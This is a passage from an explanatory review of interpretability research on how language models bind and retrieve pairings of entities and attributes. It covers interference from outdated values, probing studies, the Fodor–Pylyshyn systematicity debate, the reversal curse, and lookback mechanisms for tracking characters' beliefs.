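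In 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, or weights, $K_{50}$ rose with the number of parameters $N$:

$$K_{50}=c\,N^{0.820}$$

Under the fitted formula, doubling a model's size raises its $K_{50}$ by about 77%. The fit is fairly loose, the models come from only four families, and the researchers found the formula after seeing the data.

A second, coarser test covered 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters and recorded the smallest tested $K$ at which performance fell below the halfway line. The median was 3 for models with training recipes (data, model design and training method) from before 2023, and 16 for newer ones. Size had a limited effect among the older Pythia models, which scored between 3 and 6 at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. But the older and newer groups overlap, and in the first test, which included only three newer models, recipe made no detectable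 difference once size was taken into account.

These results don't show how many pairings a frontier model can track. The formula is based on models of at most 3 billion parameters, and the second test could not measure a capacity above 24 because it had too few nouns. The formula also fails for very small models. It predicts that a transformer with 5 million parameters can handle 0.14 pairings, but when Ravulapalli and Chadha trained such a model on the task, it learned to handle nearly four. The formula seems to describe the capacity that small models get from general training, and the architecture may allow much more. Even Qwen2.5-14B, a modest model by current standards, answered 98% of questions correctly in the eight-pairing test by Ravulapalli and colleagues described in the first section.

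An accuracy curve can't show whether a model lost a pairing or failed to retrieve it. A model that answers 60% of questions without guessing may have lost the other 40% of the pairings, or it may still hold some or all of them and fail to retrieve them. Probes can help tell these cases apart. In the eight-pairing test, they found the right action in about a third of the failures. Ravulapalli and colleagues repeated the test on eight further models, with four pairings and no random tokens. There the probes found the right action in 47% to 80% of failures, compared with 25% for picking one of the four at random. Many failures on short lists without random tokens are therefore probably failures of retrieval. Models may lose more pairings on longer lists, but the two tests used different models, and a simple probe can miss a pairing that is still there.

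Ravulapalli and Chadha also found that wrong answers in the capacity test came from neighbouring pairings no more often than chance. If the model's pointer had slipped to the next item, as it seems to do in the middle of a long list, wrong answers should often have come from neighbouring pairings. The random tokens in the test's texts may have changed the pattern.

A task that depends on several pairings at once is even harder. If an assistant needs five pairings and recalls each one 95% of the time, its chance of getting all five right is between 75% and 95%, depending on how often its errors occur together.

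### Old values that compete with the current one

Text that resembles the right answer hurts retrieval more than unrelated text does. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of values for up to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" and "landform: valley". After up to 400 updates to each category, the model had to report the latest value of each. Accuracy fell by roughly the same number of points each time the number of updates doubled, and many models ended near zero.

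With few updates, wrong answers were mostly values from just before the latest one. In a 2026 version of the paper, Wang and Sun report that as updates accumulated, the errors came from earlier and earlier in the stream, until models mostly gave the earliest values or, increasingly, values that had never appeared.

Telling the models to forget all previous updates to a category hardly helped, and their errors then clustered on the values given just before the instruction. Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a fake exchange in which the user asked for the current values, the assistant answered, and the user started a new task. With this exchange in place, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45.

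*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) tested 39 models on similar streams but asked for either the first value or the latest. With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94% for both. With 300, it fell to 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Every model did better overall on first values, but the gap varied widely. OpenAI's o1 was the best at first values and one of the worst at latest ones, while Claude 4.5 Opus was almost equally good at both. The table shows how the models went wrong.

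| What the model answered | Errors when asked for the first value | Errors when asked for the latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Another value of the same category | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| A value of another category | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| A value that was not in the text | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Almost the right value | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Fewer than 1% of the errors involved assigning one category a value that belonged to another. For example, if Ann keeps changing her order at a café, the model is likely to bring her a drink she has already rejected, but not Bob's. The holder is right and only the content is out of date, so this isn't a swap error in the usual sense.

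Chattaraj and Raj interpret the missing answers as a sign that later values had overwritten the first one. That is doubtful, since a transformer can't change its activity at earlier tokens. A model that has to report dozens of values may also simply leave some out.

Better evidence suggests that a model usually still represents the current pairing when it answers with an outdated value. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this error "stale binding". In a simple overwriting task, 331 of Qwen2.5-7B's 333 errors were old values of the right variable, and the model was nearly perfect on equally long texts without overwriting. The team also wrote dialogues in which a user's preferences about food, music and learning changed. When Qwen answered with an old preference, a probe choosing among 21 candidates still gave the current one an average probability of 85%. With shuffled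 labels, the figure was at most about 6%.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that in other binding tasks, too, the model usually picks the wrong candidate while the right one remains readable. Restating the pairing near the question raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on one long-distance test from 0 to 399 out of 400.

An old value may win partly because the old values together draw attention away from the current one. Suppose the current value's attention score is 1 point higher than that of each old value. Against one old value, it gets $e/(e+1)$, or 73% of the attention. Against three it gets 48%, and against eight only 25%, so the old values together outweigh it. But the current value still has the largest single share, so a model that picked the strongest candidate would be right. For an old value to win that comparison, something must also favour that particular value.

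In Guo and colleagues' dialogues, one such factor was repetition. When someone mentioned the old preference again near the question, Qwen gave it as the answer in 75% to 95% of cases. A person might also take that mention as a return to the old preference. When the dialogue said explicitly that the preference was no longer current, the figure fell to about 26%, which is still high.

These dialogues also produced swaps. When nobody repeated the old preference but a different kind of preference came up just before the question, Qwen confused the two kinds in 16.5% of cases, about as often as it gave an old value. So although swaps almost never occurred in the streams of categories, they may be more common in conversation.

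Newer models handle plain overwriting much better. GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 questions correctly in a test with 256 old values. Models still made many errors on longer logs of operations that depend on one another. After 2,048 operations in a warehouse or a software build, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, with nine of Opus's responses cut off at the output limit. Both answered all 40 correctly when given only the final state. The logs also required them to follow long chains of moves, so interference was not the only difficulty. Both models have since been superseded.

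### Finding the right item and misreading it

A model could answer with an old or irrelevant item because its attention goes to that item. Or its attention could reach the right item, but the content of other items could corrupt the answer. Gong (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* using the N-back task, a standard test of human working memory. The subject sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter $N$ places earlier.

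In the 2-back task, a model must say whether the current letter matches the one two places back. After r, k, t, r, the right answer is "no match", because the letter two places back is k. The first r is a lure because it matches the current letter but is three places back. Gong tested 15 open models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. On this task, the typical model wrongly reported a match for 79% of lures that were one place off, and for 4% of other non-matches.

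Gong identified the attention heads that mattered most for the task and checked which letters they attended to on each error. When models missed a true match, these heads had usually attended to the correct letter. They attended more to a neighbouring letter in only 16% of misses in 2-back, and in 7% to 8% in 3-back and 4-back. In some of the remaining misses, the heads' output already favoured the wrong answer. In others, it favoured the right answer, but later layers failed to preserve it.

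Lures gave a different result. In 91% to 96% of cases where a model accepted a lure, a neighbour of the correct position, typically the lure itself, got more attention than the correct position did. Gong argues that this is expected of heads that search for a letter, since the letter was at the lure's position. The model did not use the information it had about how far back the letter was. A probe correctly identified 95% of the accepted lures as lures in 2-back and 86% in 3-back. These errors are a kind of swap, in which the model links a letter to the wrong position while a probe can still read the right link.

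Gong then changed the models' internal activity and measured the effect on $d'$, a score that is 0 for guessing and rises as a model better distinguishes matches from non-matches. The median $d'$ was 2.57 in 1-back and 0.91 in 4-back.

| Change to the model | Median change in $d'$ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the main heads' attention | +0.05 |
| Halve the letter information at every earlier item except the right one | +0.60 |
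| Remove equally many random directions instead | −0.03 |
| Remove the letter information at the right item | −1.54 |

This supports the second explanation, that the bottleneck is in the readout, where other letters interfere with the decision. The successful change requires knowing which item is right, so it can test the explanation but not fix the problem. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, similarly find that pretrained models store several items in overlapping form and must suppress the irrelevant ones to recall the right one. A transformer with only two layers can learn such tasks perfectly, so the architecture itself does not impose the limit.

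This seems to conflict with the results on stale binding. Guo and colleagues found that when Qwen failed, a larger share of its attention went to old values, and that redirecting attention to the current value corrected most of these errors in several model families. The lures suggest how both findings could hold. An old order of Ann's contains her name, just as a lure contains the current letter, so attention that searches by content will find it too. Sharpening attention would then favour whichever item already received the most attention, even if it was the wrong one, whereas Guo and colleagues directed attention to the right one.

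### Two pairings at one token

In most of these tests, each pairing has its own token. Bogdan and Lindsey asked what happens when one token has to carry information about two people, such as when their probes read Alice's trait from Bob's tokens.

An ordinary probe looks for a trait in one fixed form. Bogdan and Lindsey suspected that Alice's trait takes one form at her own tokens and another at Bob's, so they built a probe that could learn several forms. They trained it on Qwen3-32B's activity for 10,000 texts. Each text described eight characters in four sentences apiece, and each description implied one of 15 traits. Their multi-slot probe has two parts:

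- Four classifiers, each of which learns its own way of reading traits from the activity at a full stop.
- A router for each character, which decides how much weight to give each classifier at that point in the text.

The probe's prediction for character $e$ at position $t$ is

$$\mathbf p_{e,t}=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_{e,t,k}\,\mathbf z_{k,t}\Big)$$

where $\mathbf z_{k,t}$ contains classifier $k$'s scores for the 15 traits and $\alpha_{e,t,k}$ is the weight from the router.

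The classifiers specialised during training without being assigned roles. One decoded the trait of the character the text was currently describing, and another decoded the trait of the character described just before. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot. The two slots use almost unrelated directions in the model's activity (the two classifiers' weights have a correlation of 0.11), so one token can hold both traits without mixing them. Traits of earlier characters were harder to decode, except for the first character's.

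To find out what the slots do, the researchers changed the activity at particular tokens and watched the answers.

| Question | Slots that the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| Is anyone in the list tall? | Current |
| What is the tall character's name? | Current |
| Who came after Alice? | Current and prior |
| Do any neighbours have opposite traits? | Current and prior |

For the question about the name, the researchers patched in activity from a text where Alice and another character had exchanged traits. Patching those two characters' own tokens changed the answer, but patching the tokens of the characters after them did not. For the question about opposites, they altered the activity at Bob's trait as if the character before him had the opposite trait, which made the model more likely to report a conflict. The prior-entity slot therefore seems to help the model compare neighbouring characters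 but not look up facts about one of them.

This limitation matters in sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." At "food", the model has to record both that Alice prepares it and that Bob consumes it. Bogdan and Lindsey asked models to complete statements such as "Bob is the one who prepares" with a single word, and compared the results with two controls:

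- **Separated:** "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." Each pairing has its own sentence.
- **Flipped:** "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob." The people come after the food, so the model can store one pairing at each name.

Most models were almost perfect on the separated version and did much better on the flipped version than on the original. On the original, Qwen3-32B scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, also regularly made mistakes. The flipped version uses a more familiar construction, which may explain part of the difference.

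Even a score of 75% would not count as success, because a model that stored only one of the two pairings at each object would answer half the questions correctly and guess right on about half of the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, succeeded most consistently. How they do it is unknown. They may store each combination of person and verb as a unit, keep the pairings in separate slots, or spread them over neighbouring tokens, with one at "food" and the other at the full stop.

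The failures on this test look more like losses than swaps. A model that reliably swapped the pairings would score close to 0%, as LLaMA did when Feng and Steinhardt exchanged its binding IDs. A score near 50% suggests that the model often has no usable pairing, though the average could include both kinds of error. The models had to answer immediately, whereas a model that reasons in writing can first split the sentence into separate statements, which gives each pairing its own tokens.

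### Slots follow the current speaker

Bogdan and Lindsey repeated the probing with conversations in which the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. The current-entity and prior-entity slots appeared again. The probe, now with five classifiers, also found a slot for characters that the current speaker, whether user or assistant, had described earlier.

So the model did not have one slot reserved for the user's statements and another for the assistant's. A tool that looked for the user's information in a fixed set of directions would find the assistant's half the time. Interpreting the slot also requires knowing whose turn it was.

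The probe could read the user's characters for a little longer than the assistant's. But when the user and the assistant described themselves instead of a third person, the probe showed no special treatment of either, and the same was true in two larger models. The extra slots differed between model families and became less clear when a turn described several characters. The evidence for these slots comes only from probes, so the model may not use them.

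### How people's errors compare

People also accept lures in the N-back task far more often than other wrong letters, and psychologists usually explain this as competition between items still in memory. Gong's results fit that account. But similar errors can have different causes, and nobody can inspect or edit a person's memory in as much detail as a model's.

Models resemble people less in how they handle outdated values. Chattaraj and Raj note that in comparable experiments, people usually have more trouble recalling the old item after learning a new one, whereas all 39 models had more trouble with the new one. The human result depends on the procedure and can reverse after long practice with the old items. Wang and Sun note that as outdated items accumulate, people's recall of the latest item levels off, whereas the models' accuracy kept falling. People's recall apparently levels off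 because they unbind old associations before forming new ones, and they can also forget on instruction to some extent.

The closest human parallel to a true swap is the illusory conjunction, in which people whose attention is overloaded match features to the wrong objects. More attention would not obviously help a model with "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", because the model's difficulty is finding somewhere to store the second pairing. Bogdan and Lindsey consider the sentence trivial for a human reader, although they did not test human readers.

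## Do language models have the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn said networks lack?

Anyone who can understand "Ann loves Bob" can also understand "Bob loves Ann". This property of thought and language is called systematicity. It depends on binding, because the two thoughts contain the same items and differ only in who fills which role. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, used it to argue against connectionists, the researchers who model the mind with neural networks. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

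1. Thought is systematic. Nobody can think that John loves the girl without also being able to think that the girl loves John.
2. A symbol system explains why. If the mind builds the first thought from reusable parts (John, loves, the girl), it already has everything it needs to build the second.
3. A network without such parts does not explain systematicity, because it could have one thought and lack the other.
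4. A network that has the parts, and processes them according to how they fit together, merely implements a symbol system, much as a computer chip implements a program.
5. So networks either fail as a theory of thought or offer no new theory.

To show what a mind without systematicity would be like, Fodor and Pylyshyn compare it to someone who learns a language from a phrase book. You could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and not know how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in that position, and Fodor and Pylyshyn think most animals probably aren't either. If you can teach an animal to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle, you can presumably teach it to choose one of a triangle larger than a square.

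A network could have one unit for "John as the one who loves" and another for "John as the one who is loved". It would then distinguish the two thoughts, but step 3 would still count against it. The two units would have no more in common with each other than with a unit for "has a handle", so a network that had one would give us no reason to expect the other.

Aizawa (2020) makes the same point with playing-card symbols in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*. Suppose a mind stores "John loves Mary" as a heart and "Mary loves John" as a club. It could lose the first thought and keep the second. But a mind that builds both thoughts from the same parts can lose the first only by losing a part or the rule for combining the parts, and then it loses the second too.

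### Are the parts really there?

Smolensky's answer was the tensor product, which multiplies each filler by its role and adds the results. He argued that a network could store structured thoughts this way without being a traditional symbol system, because the parts blend into one pattern but the network can still recover them.

Fodor and McLaughlin objected to this blending in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990). They stipulated that one item is a classical constituent of another only if it is present whenever the other is. For example, anyone who writes "John loves Mary" also writes "John". But a network can produce the blended pattern for the whole thought without producing the pattern for John. They argued that the pattern for John can't cause anything when it isn't present, so the network's processing can't depend on John's role in the thought.

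The philosopher Tim van Gelder accepted that the parts were not present in this sense, and took this as evidence that networks offer a genuinely different theory. David Chalmers reported a network that correctly processed such blended patterns without first extracting their parts.

Aydede argued in *Language of Thought* (1997) that both sides were wrong about what a symbol system is. Fodor and Pylyshyn had defined it by two conditions: complex representations get their meaning from their parts and how those parts combine, and processing responds to that structure. Neither condition specifies how the system must physically store the parts, so a network that met both with blended patterns would still be a symbol system. If Smolensky succeeded, he would therefore have implemented a symbol system rather than found an alternative to one. Aydede thought it was still unknown whether blended patterns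 could meet the second condition.

Researchers can now test this by editing a model's activity. When McCoy and colleagues moved "polite" from the tourists to the economists inside GPT-OSS, the model's continuation usually changed to match, so the part and its role do affect what the model does. Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that the model responded only to the new total activity, and that only the researchers singled out the part.

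That reply is weaker when a transformer keeps the parts at separate tokens. When it reads "Ann wants tea", it has activity at both "Ann" and "tea", and attention can read from either. These parts are present whenever the whole is, which is close to what Fodor and McLaughlin required. Their objection applies better to a single token that holds many role-filler pairs.

### Would a symbol system guarantee systematicity?

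Fodor and McLaughlin also objected, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that one can train a network to recognise "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Some networks may be systematic, but nothing about networks in general ensures it, so systematicity would be an accident. They wanted a theory from which systematicity follows as a matter of natural law.

Chalmers replied that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument proves too much. If no network could be systematic, then even a network that implements a symbol system could not be. Human thought could not be systematic either, because the brain is a network.

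Several philosophers, including Aizawa, replied that symbol systems do not guarantee systematicity either. Consider a tiny grammar with three rules:

- A sentence is a subject, then "loves", then an object.
- "John" is a subject.
- "Mary" is an object.

This grammar has parts and a rule for combining them, but it can produce only "John loves Mary". To get "Mary loves John", we have to let any name be a subject or an object. Adding this is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the general idea of a symbol system.

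Philosophers draw opposite conclusions from this symmetry. Robert Hadley holds that both theories explain systematicity, given suitable assumptions. Aizawa (2003), in *The Systematicity of Inference*, holds that neither does, because both depend on arbitrary assumptions.

The dispute conflates three questions: whether a network can be systematic, whether trained networks are, and whether their architecture explains it. A network clearly can be systematic, since engineers can build one that copies the circuits of an ordinary computer. Smolensky (2019) similarly argues in a lecture that if a network can meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's own strict definition of systematicity, no argument can show that networks are incapable of it in principle. Answering the other two questions requires experiments.

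### Are trained networks systematic?

Hadley proposed increasingly strict tests of systematicity. The weakest requires a network to handle a sequence of words that was not in its training data. Strong systematicity requires it to handle "Mary loves John" even if "Mary" was never the subject of a training sentence. Strong semantic systematicity also requires it to work out what the sentence means.

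In 2018, João Loula, Marco Baroni and Brenden Lake trained recurrent networks to carry out commands such as "jump around left", which meant making four left jumps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the networks also handled "jump around right", although it never appeared in training. But they did very badly when commands were longer, or even shorter, than those in training, so they had apparently not learned a general way to work out a command's meaning from its parts.

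Lake and Baroni later got much better results by training a network on a long series of small tasks. The same words meant different things in different tasks, so memorising a word's meaning in one task did not help in the next. The network then generalised to new combinations about as systematically as people did, but it still could not handle much longer sequences.

*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) argues that such tests should be combined with evidence from inside the network, because systematic behaviour and systematic representations differ. Earlier sections described some of that evidence. Binding IDs could link either person with either country, as systematicity requires, and McCoy and colleagues' formula worked for most combinations they had left out when fitting it.

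### Variables inside a language model

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for something closer to the variables of a symbol system. They gave Llama 3 70B two examples of a pattern and asked it to complete a third:

- **ABA:** "pen hat pen", "dog cup dog", "key map …". The answer is "key".
- **ABB:** "pen hat hat", "dog cup cup", "key map …". The answer is "map".

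The team used random tokens, so the words themselves gave no clue. The psychologist Gary Marcus had used similar patterns with seven-month-old infants to argue that the human mind processes symbols. Llama was right 95% of the time, and Yang and colleagues traced its answers to three groups of attention heads:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, match the last word of each example to the earlier word that is the same. They pass on that word's position rather than the word itself, which marks the last word as an A or a B.
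2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, use these marks to predict whether the missing word should be an A or a B.
3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, find the word in the unfinished example that has the predicted role. For an A, that is "key".

To check that the first group carries roles rather than words, the team compared examples such as "pen hat pen" and "hat pen pen". Both end in "pen", but it is an A in the first and a B in the second. When they copied the heads' output at the final "pen" from the second kind of example into the first, the model's preference shifted from "key" towards "map". The team identified the second group with a similar test at the end of the text. To find the third, they kept the rule the same and swapped the two words in the unfinished example.

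They also disabled heads one after another, starting with the most important in each group. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead disabled the least important heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same effect.

The variables are not completely abstract, because the output of the first two groups depended mostly on the role but also contained traces of the particular word. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might help explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. The evidence comes from one model and a very simple rule, which depends on whether two words are the same. That is easier to detect than who loves whom.

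### Architecture or training data?

Llama developed its symbol abstraction heads during training, without anyone designing them. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB task to find out what makes such mechanisms appear. Each text contained one complete example and the first two words of another.

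Transformers the size of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two groups. Instead, they kept the two possible answers in separate sets of directions, and later layers rotated these when the rule required it, so that the right word ended up where the model reads out its answer.

Li and Webb measured how far a network relied on abstract roles by trying to make it follow the other rule. They averaged its activity at the last word of the complete example over many ABA texts, and did the same for ABB. On a new ABA text, they then changed the activity $z$ at that word in every layer:

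$$z\leftarrow z-\hat e_{\mathrm{ABA}}+\hat e_{\mathrm{ABB}}$$

The words stayed the same. If the network uses a general representation of the role, it should now give the ABB answer. Li and Webb recorded the flip rate, the share of texts where it does, when each network first became accurate on its task.

| What they varied | Least diverse training | Flip rate | Most diverse training | Flip rate |
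|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of words that only ever had one role | All | Near 0% | None | 98% |

The networks trained on 200 examples had memorised them and failed on new texts. But a network with a vocabulary of 100 words and two rules answered new texts correctly and still had a flip rate of only 5%. It had found another solution, apparently based on statistics about individual words. When Li and Webb kept training such a network long after it had become accurate, its flip rate eventually rose sharply.

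The last row of the table is the most relevant to Fodor and Pylyshyn. In the extreme case, half the words were always an A in training and the other half always a B, so a network could memorize each word's role. Li and Webb then tested the networks with the roles reversed. This is a small version of Hadley's test of strong systematicity, in which "Mary" appears as a subject for the first time. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, but those with much larger vocabularies passed, perhaps because the rule was easier to learn than thousands of separate associations.

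Li and Webb also removed features of the transformer that might seem necessary for processing symbols. The flip rate still reached 100% in networks that used different weights for each position in the text, and in networks that used the same numbers for queries, keys and values. It was about 90% when a small learned network replaced the dot product in attention. A plain multilayer network with no attention also reached 100% in all five runs, although it took about twice as long to train.

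Li and Webb found much the same on a binding task, with texts such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". Swapping the networks' binding IDs redirected the answer every time when any word could be an entity or an attribute, but only 44% of the time when each word could be only one or the other. Ordinary text is closer to the second case, since "Ann" is usually a person and "tea" is usually something a person might want. But real names also appear in many roles, which this small task does not capture.

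These results bear on the third question, whether the architecture explains systematicity. Fodor and McLaughlin were right that the architecture doesn't guarantee systematicity, since the same transformer became systematic or not depending on its training data. But diverse data are a better explanation than the arbitrary assumptions that Aizawa criticises, because researchers can measure and vary the diversity of the data and use it to predict which networks will pass a test of systematicity.

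Li and Webb go further and conclude that data, not architecture, are the main cause. That may be too strong for language in general, because their texts were only five words long and the network without attention had a fixed number of word positions. The task therefore did not test whether a network could apply what it had learned to much longer texts, which is where the earlier command-following networks failed.

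### Knowing a fact in only one direction

A model that learns in training that Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone often fails to name Mary Stone's husband. This failure, called the reversal curse, affects facts stored in the model's weights. When the fact is in the prompt, models can usually answer in either direction. For example, if the prompt says that Ann wants tea, they can usually answer both "What does Ann want?" and "Who wants tea?".

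Boshi Wang and Huan Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, point out that the web contains more than enough examples from which to learn that wives have husbands. They conclude that transformers lack something that more data won't supply. (They are not the Wang and Sun who studied outdated values in the previous section.)

To test this, they invented six pairs of opposite relations, such as wife and husband, and two groups of entities. They trained a transformer on facts about the first group in both directions, so it could learn how the relations reverse. For the second group, they trained it on each fact in only one direction and tested whether it could produce the other.

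The transformer learned to reverse facts when every entity had its own vector. It scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means that it always ranked the right entity first, with the best results coming from the larger groups. But when it had to learn the entities from two-word names, such as a first name and a surname, with each word shared by ten entities, its accuracy was 0.0%, and changing the number of layers made no difference.

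Wang and Sun propose two causes, both failures of binding. The first is inconsistency. A model represents Mary Stone in its early layers when it reads her name, but in its late layers when it is about to produce her name. If it doesn't link the two representations, what it learns about one isn't available to the other.

The second cause is entanglement. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are a model's vectors for two people, and it computes them from patterns of activity $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Training on both at once changes the first person's vector by

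$$\Delta a=-\eta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}-\eta\,(\alpha\cdot\beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the training step and $L$ is the error to be reduced. The first term is the intended correction. The second is a share of the correction meant for the other person, and it grows with the overlap $\alpha\cdot\beta$. This is much like the crosstalk between overlapping roles in a tensor product, except that it happens during learning. People with similar names are likely to have overlapping patterns.

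To reduce the inconsistency, Wang and Sun trained a model to predict its own internal representation of the next entity instead of the next word. The model could then reverse many facts, but it did worse with more layers and with more shared names. Adding a memory layer that in effect gives each name its own storage improved the results considerably, while making the model wider helped only a little. The memory layer did not help an ordinary transformer, so inconsistency seems to be the first obstacle. Both remedies required the researchers to know where the entities were and which names went with them, and this information would be hard to supply for ordinary text.

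The reversal curse differs somewhat from the failure that Fodor and Pylyshyn described. It involves two statements of the same fact, such as "Tom's wife is Mary" and "Mary's husband is Tom", whereas "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" are different thoughts, and one can be true without the other. A model that fails to recall that Mary's husband is Tom may still understand the sentence when it reads it. The curse casts doubt on whether the model stores the fact as a pairing that it can use starting from either person.

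### Which horn of the dilemma?

Fodor and Pylyshyn can claim support both from networks that fail at abstract patterns and from a model that handles them well. Li and Webb's networks with small vocabularies and fixed roles showed little sign of abstract roles inside, and they failed when the roles changed, as step 3 would lead one to expect. Llama, which handles such patterns well, has something like variables and a way to look up their values. Yang and colleagues say their results can be seen as vindicating the view that some kind of symbol processing is necessary.

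Connectionists can answer that the networks learned these mechanisms from data and only approximate a symbol system. McCoy and colleagues argue that symbols are central to what a network does, but that its behaviour departs from that of an exact symbol system. They therefore reject both the view that networks make symbols unnecessary and the view that successful networks must implement a symbol system.

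For text that a model is currently reading, the evidence favours the second horn, that the network implements a symbol system, but how it does so affects what the model gets right and wrong. As the previous two sections described, models confuse neighbouring entries more often than distant ones, and can lose a pairing because two people's details are in the same sentence. A conventional program with a table of customers and drinks would not make these errors. To explain them, we need to know how the model stores and retrieves its pairings.

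Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that networks lack systematicity still partly holds for facts stored in a model's weights. A symbol system that had stored the fact that Tom Smith is married to Mary Stone would need only one general rule to answer questions about either of them. Wang and Sun's ordinary transformers did not learn that rule, even after training on tens of thousands of facts stated in both directions.

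## How does a model represent a belief that differs from the facts?

In the café, Ann wants tea and Bob believes she wants coffee. A model that reads the exchange has to answer "tea" when asked what Ann wants and "coffee" when asked what Bob thinks she wants. Researchers found most of the mechanisms described so far using texts in which only the facts matter. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of how a model handles beliefs, tracing information through the model's layers from the story to the answer.

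CausalToM is a set of simple stories named after theory of mind (ToM), the ability to work out what others believe and want. Each story has two characters, two objects and two states. For example, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Some versions add two sentences about whether each character can observe the other's actions. The bottle and the cup are opaque, and under the instructions given to the model, characters have beliefs only about actions they performed or observed. If Bob could not observe Carla, the correct answer to "What does Bob believe the cup contains?" is "unknown".

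Patching requires pairs of texts that differ in only one respect. Existing test stories were hard to use for this because changing one event often makes the rest of the story nonsensical. In CausalToM, the researchers could change any name, object or drink separately.

They studied the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-405B. All three answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, both with and without the sentences about who could observe whom. Most of the smaller models they tried could not do this. The layer numbers below are for Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers. The other two models showed the same pattern.

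### One question, two lookbacks

In a lookback, the model makes two copies of a piece of reference information, called the source, such as "first character". It stores one copy, the address, at an earlier token with the payload, which is information it may need later. It stores the other copy, the pointer, at the token where it needs the payload. The pointer shapes the query and the address shapes the key, so attention can match the two and copy the payload to the later token.

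Suppose the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. The model finds the answer like this:

1. At "Bob" and "bottle", it marks each as the first of its kind, using the ordering IDs described earlier. These marks are the source (layers 20 to 34).
2. It copies both marks to "beer", where they form the address. The payload beside them is another ordering ID, "first drink" (layers 33 to 38).
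3. When the question names Bob and the bottle, it copies their marks to the final token, the colon after "Answer". This is the pointer, and it is in place by layer 34.
4. Attention matches the pointer to the address at "beer" and brings back "first drink". This is the binding lookback.
5. "First drink" now becomes the pointer for a second search. It matches the same mark at "beer" and brings back the word itself. This is the answer lookback, and it happens between layers 52 and 56.

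Prakash and colleagues suggest that a model might learn to work this way because it processes the story before it receives the question. Storing addresses alongside information that might matter takes less computation than working out the answer to every possible question.

### The unexpected beer

The best evidence for this account comes from patching the final token. The story above is followed by a question about what Carla believes the cup contains, and the right answer is "coffee". A second story introduces Carla and the cup first and uses new drinks, so the right answer to the same question is "tea". The researchers copied the activity at the final token from the second story into the first.

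| Layers patched | Model's answer | What the copied activity seems to contain |
|---|---|---|
| None | Coffee | |
| 34 to 52 | Beer | "First drink" |
| After 56 | Tea | The word "tea" |

The switch to "tea" happened in all 80 cases, but it is the weaker evidence. By the late layers, the activity at the final token has to encode the word the model is about to write, however the model found it. Copying that activity would therefore transfer the word under almost any theory.

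"Beer" is the wrong answer for both stories, but the model would give it if the copied activity contained a reference to the "first drink", which is tea in the second story and beer in the first. If the activity had contained the word "tea", the model would have answered "tea", and if it had contained nothing relevant, the model would have stayed with "coffee". Prakash and colleagues predicted the answer "beer" from their account, and it is hard to see what else would produce it so consistently.

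Researchers tested the binding lookback similarly, by reversing the order of the two story sentences and copying the model's activity at each drink in the reversed story to the same drink in the original. The words at the patched tokens stayed the same, but the marks stored with them were swapped. Between layers 33 and 38, this made the model answer with the other drink.

To locate the source, they swapped the marks at the character and object tokens. This changed the answer only when they also held the activations at the drink tokens fixed. Otherwise, the model built both the address and the pointer from the swapped marks, so the two still matched. Feng and Steinhardt had seen the same effect when they swapped both sets of binding IDs, which restored the correct answers.

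### When one character watches another

If the story says that Bob can observe Carla, Bob should also know what is in the cup. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model then uses a third lookback, in which it creates a visibility ID at the sentence that says who can observe whom, leaves one copy there as an address and sends another to the question as a pointer. The payload lets the model use Carla's information when it answers a question about Bob.

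The team took a story in which Bob could not observe Carla and patched in activity from one in which he could. If the patch worked, the answer would change from "unknown" to "coffee".

- Patching only the visibility sentence worked in layers 10 to 23.
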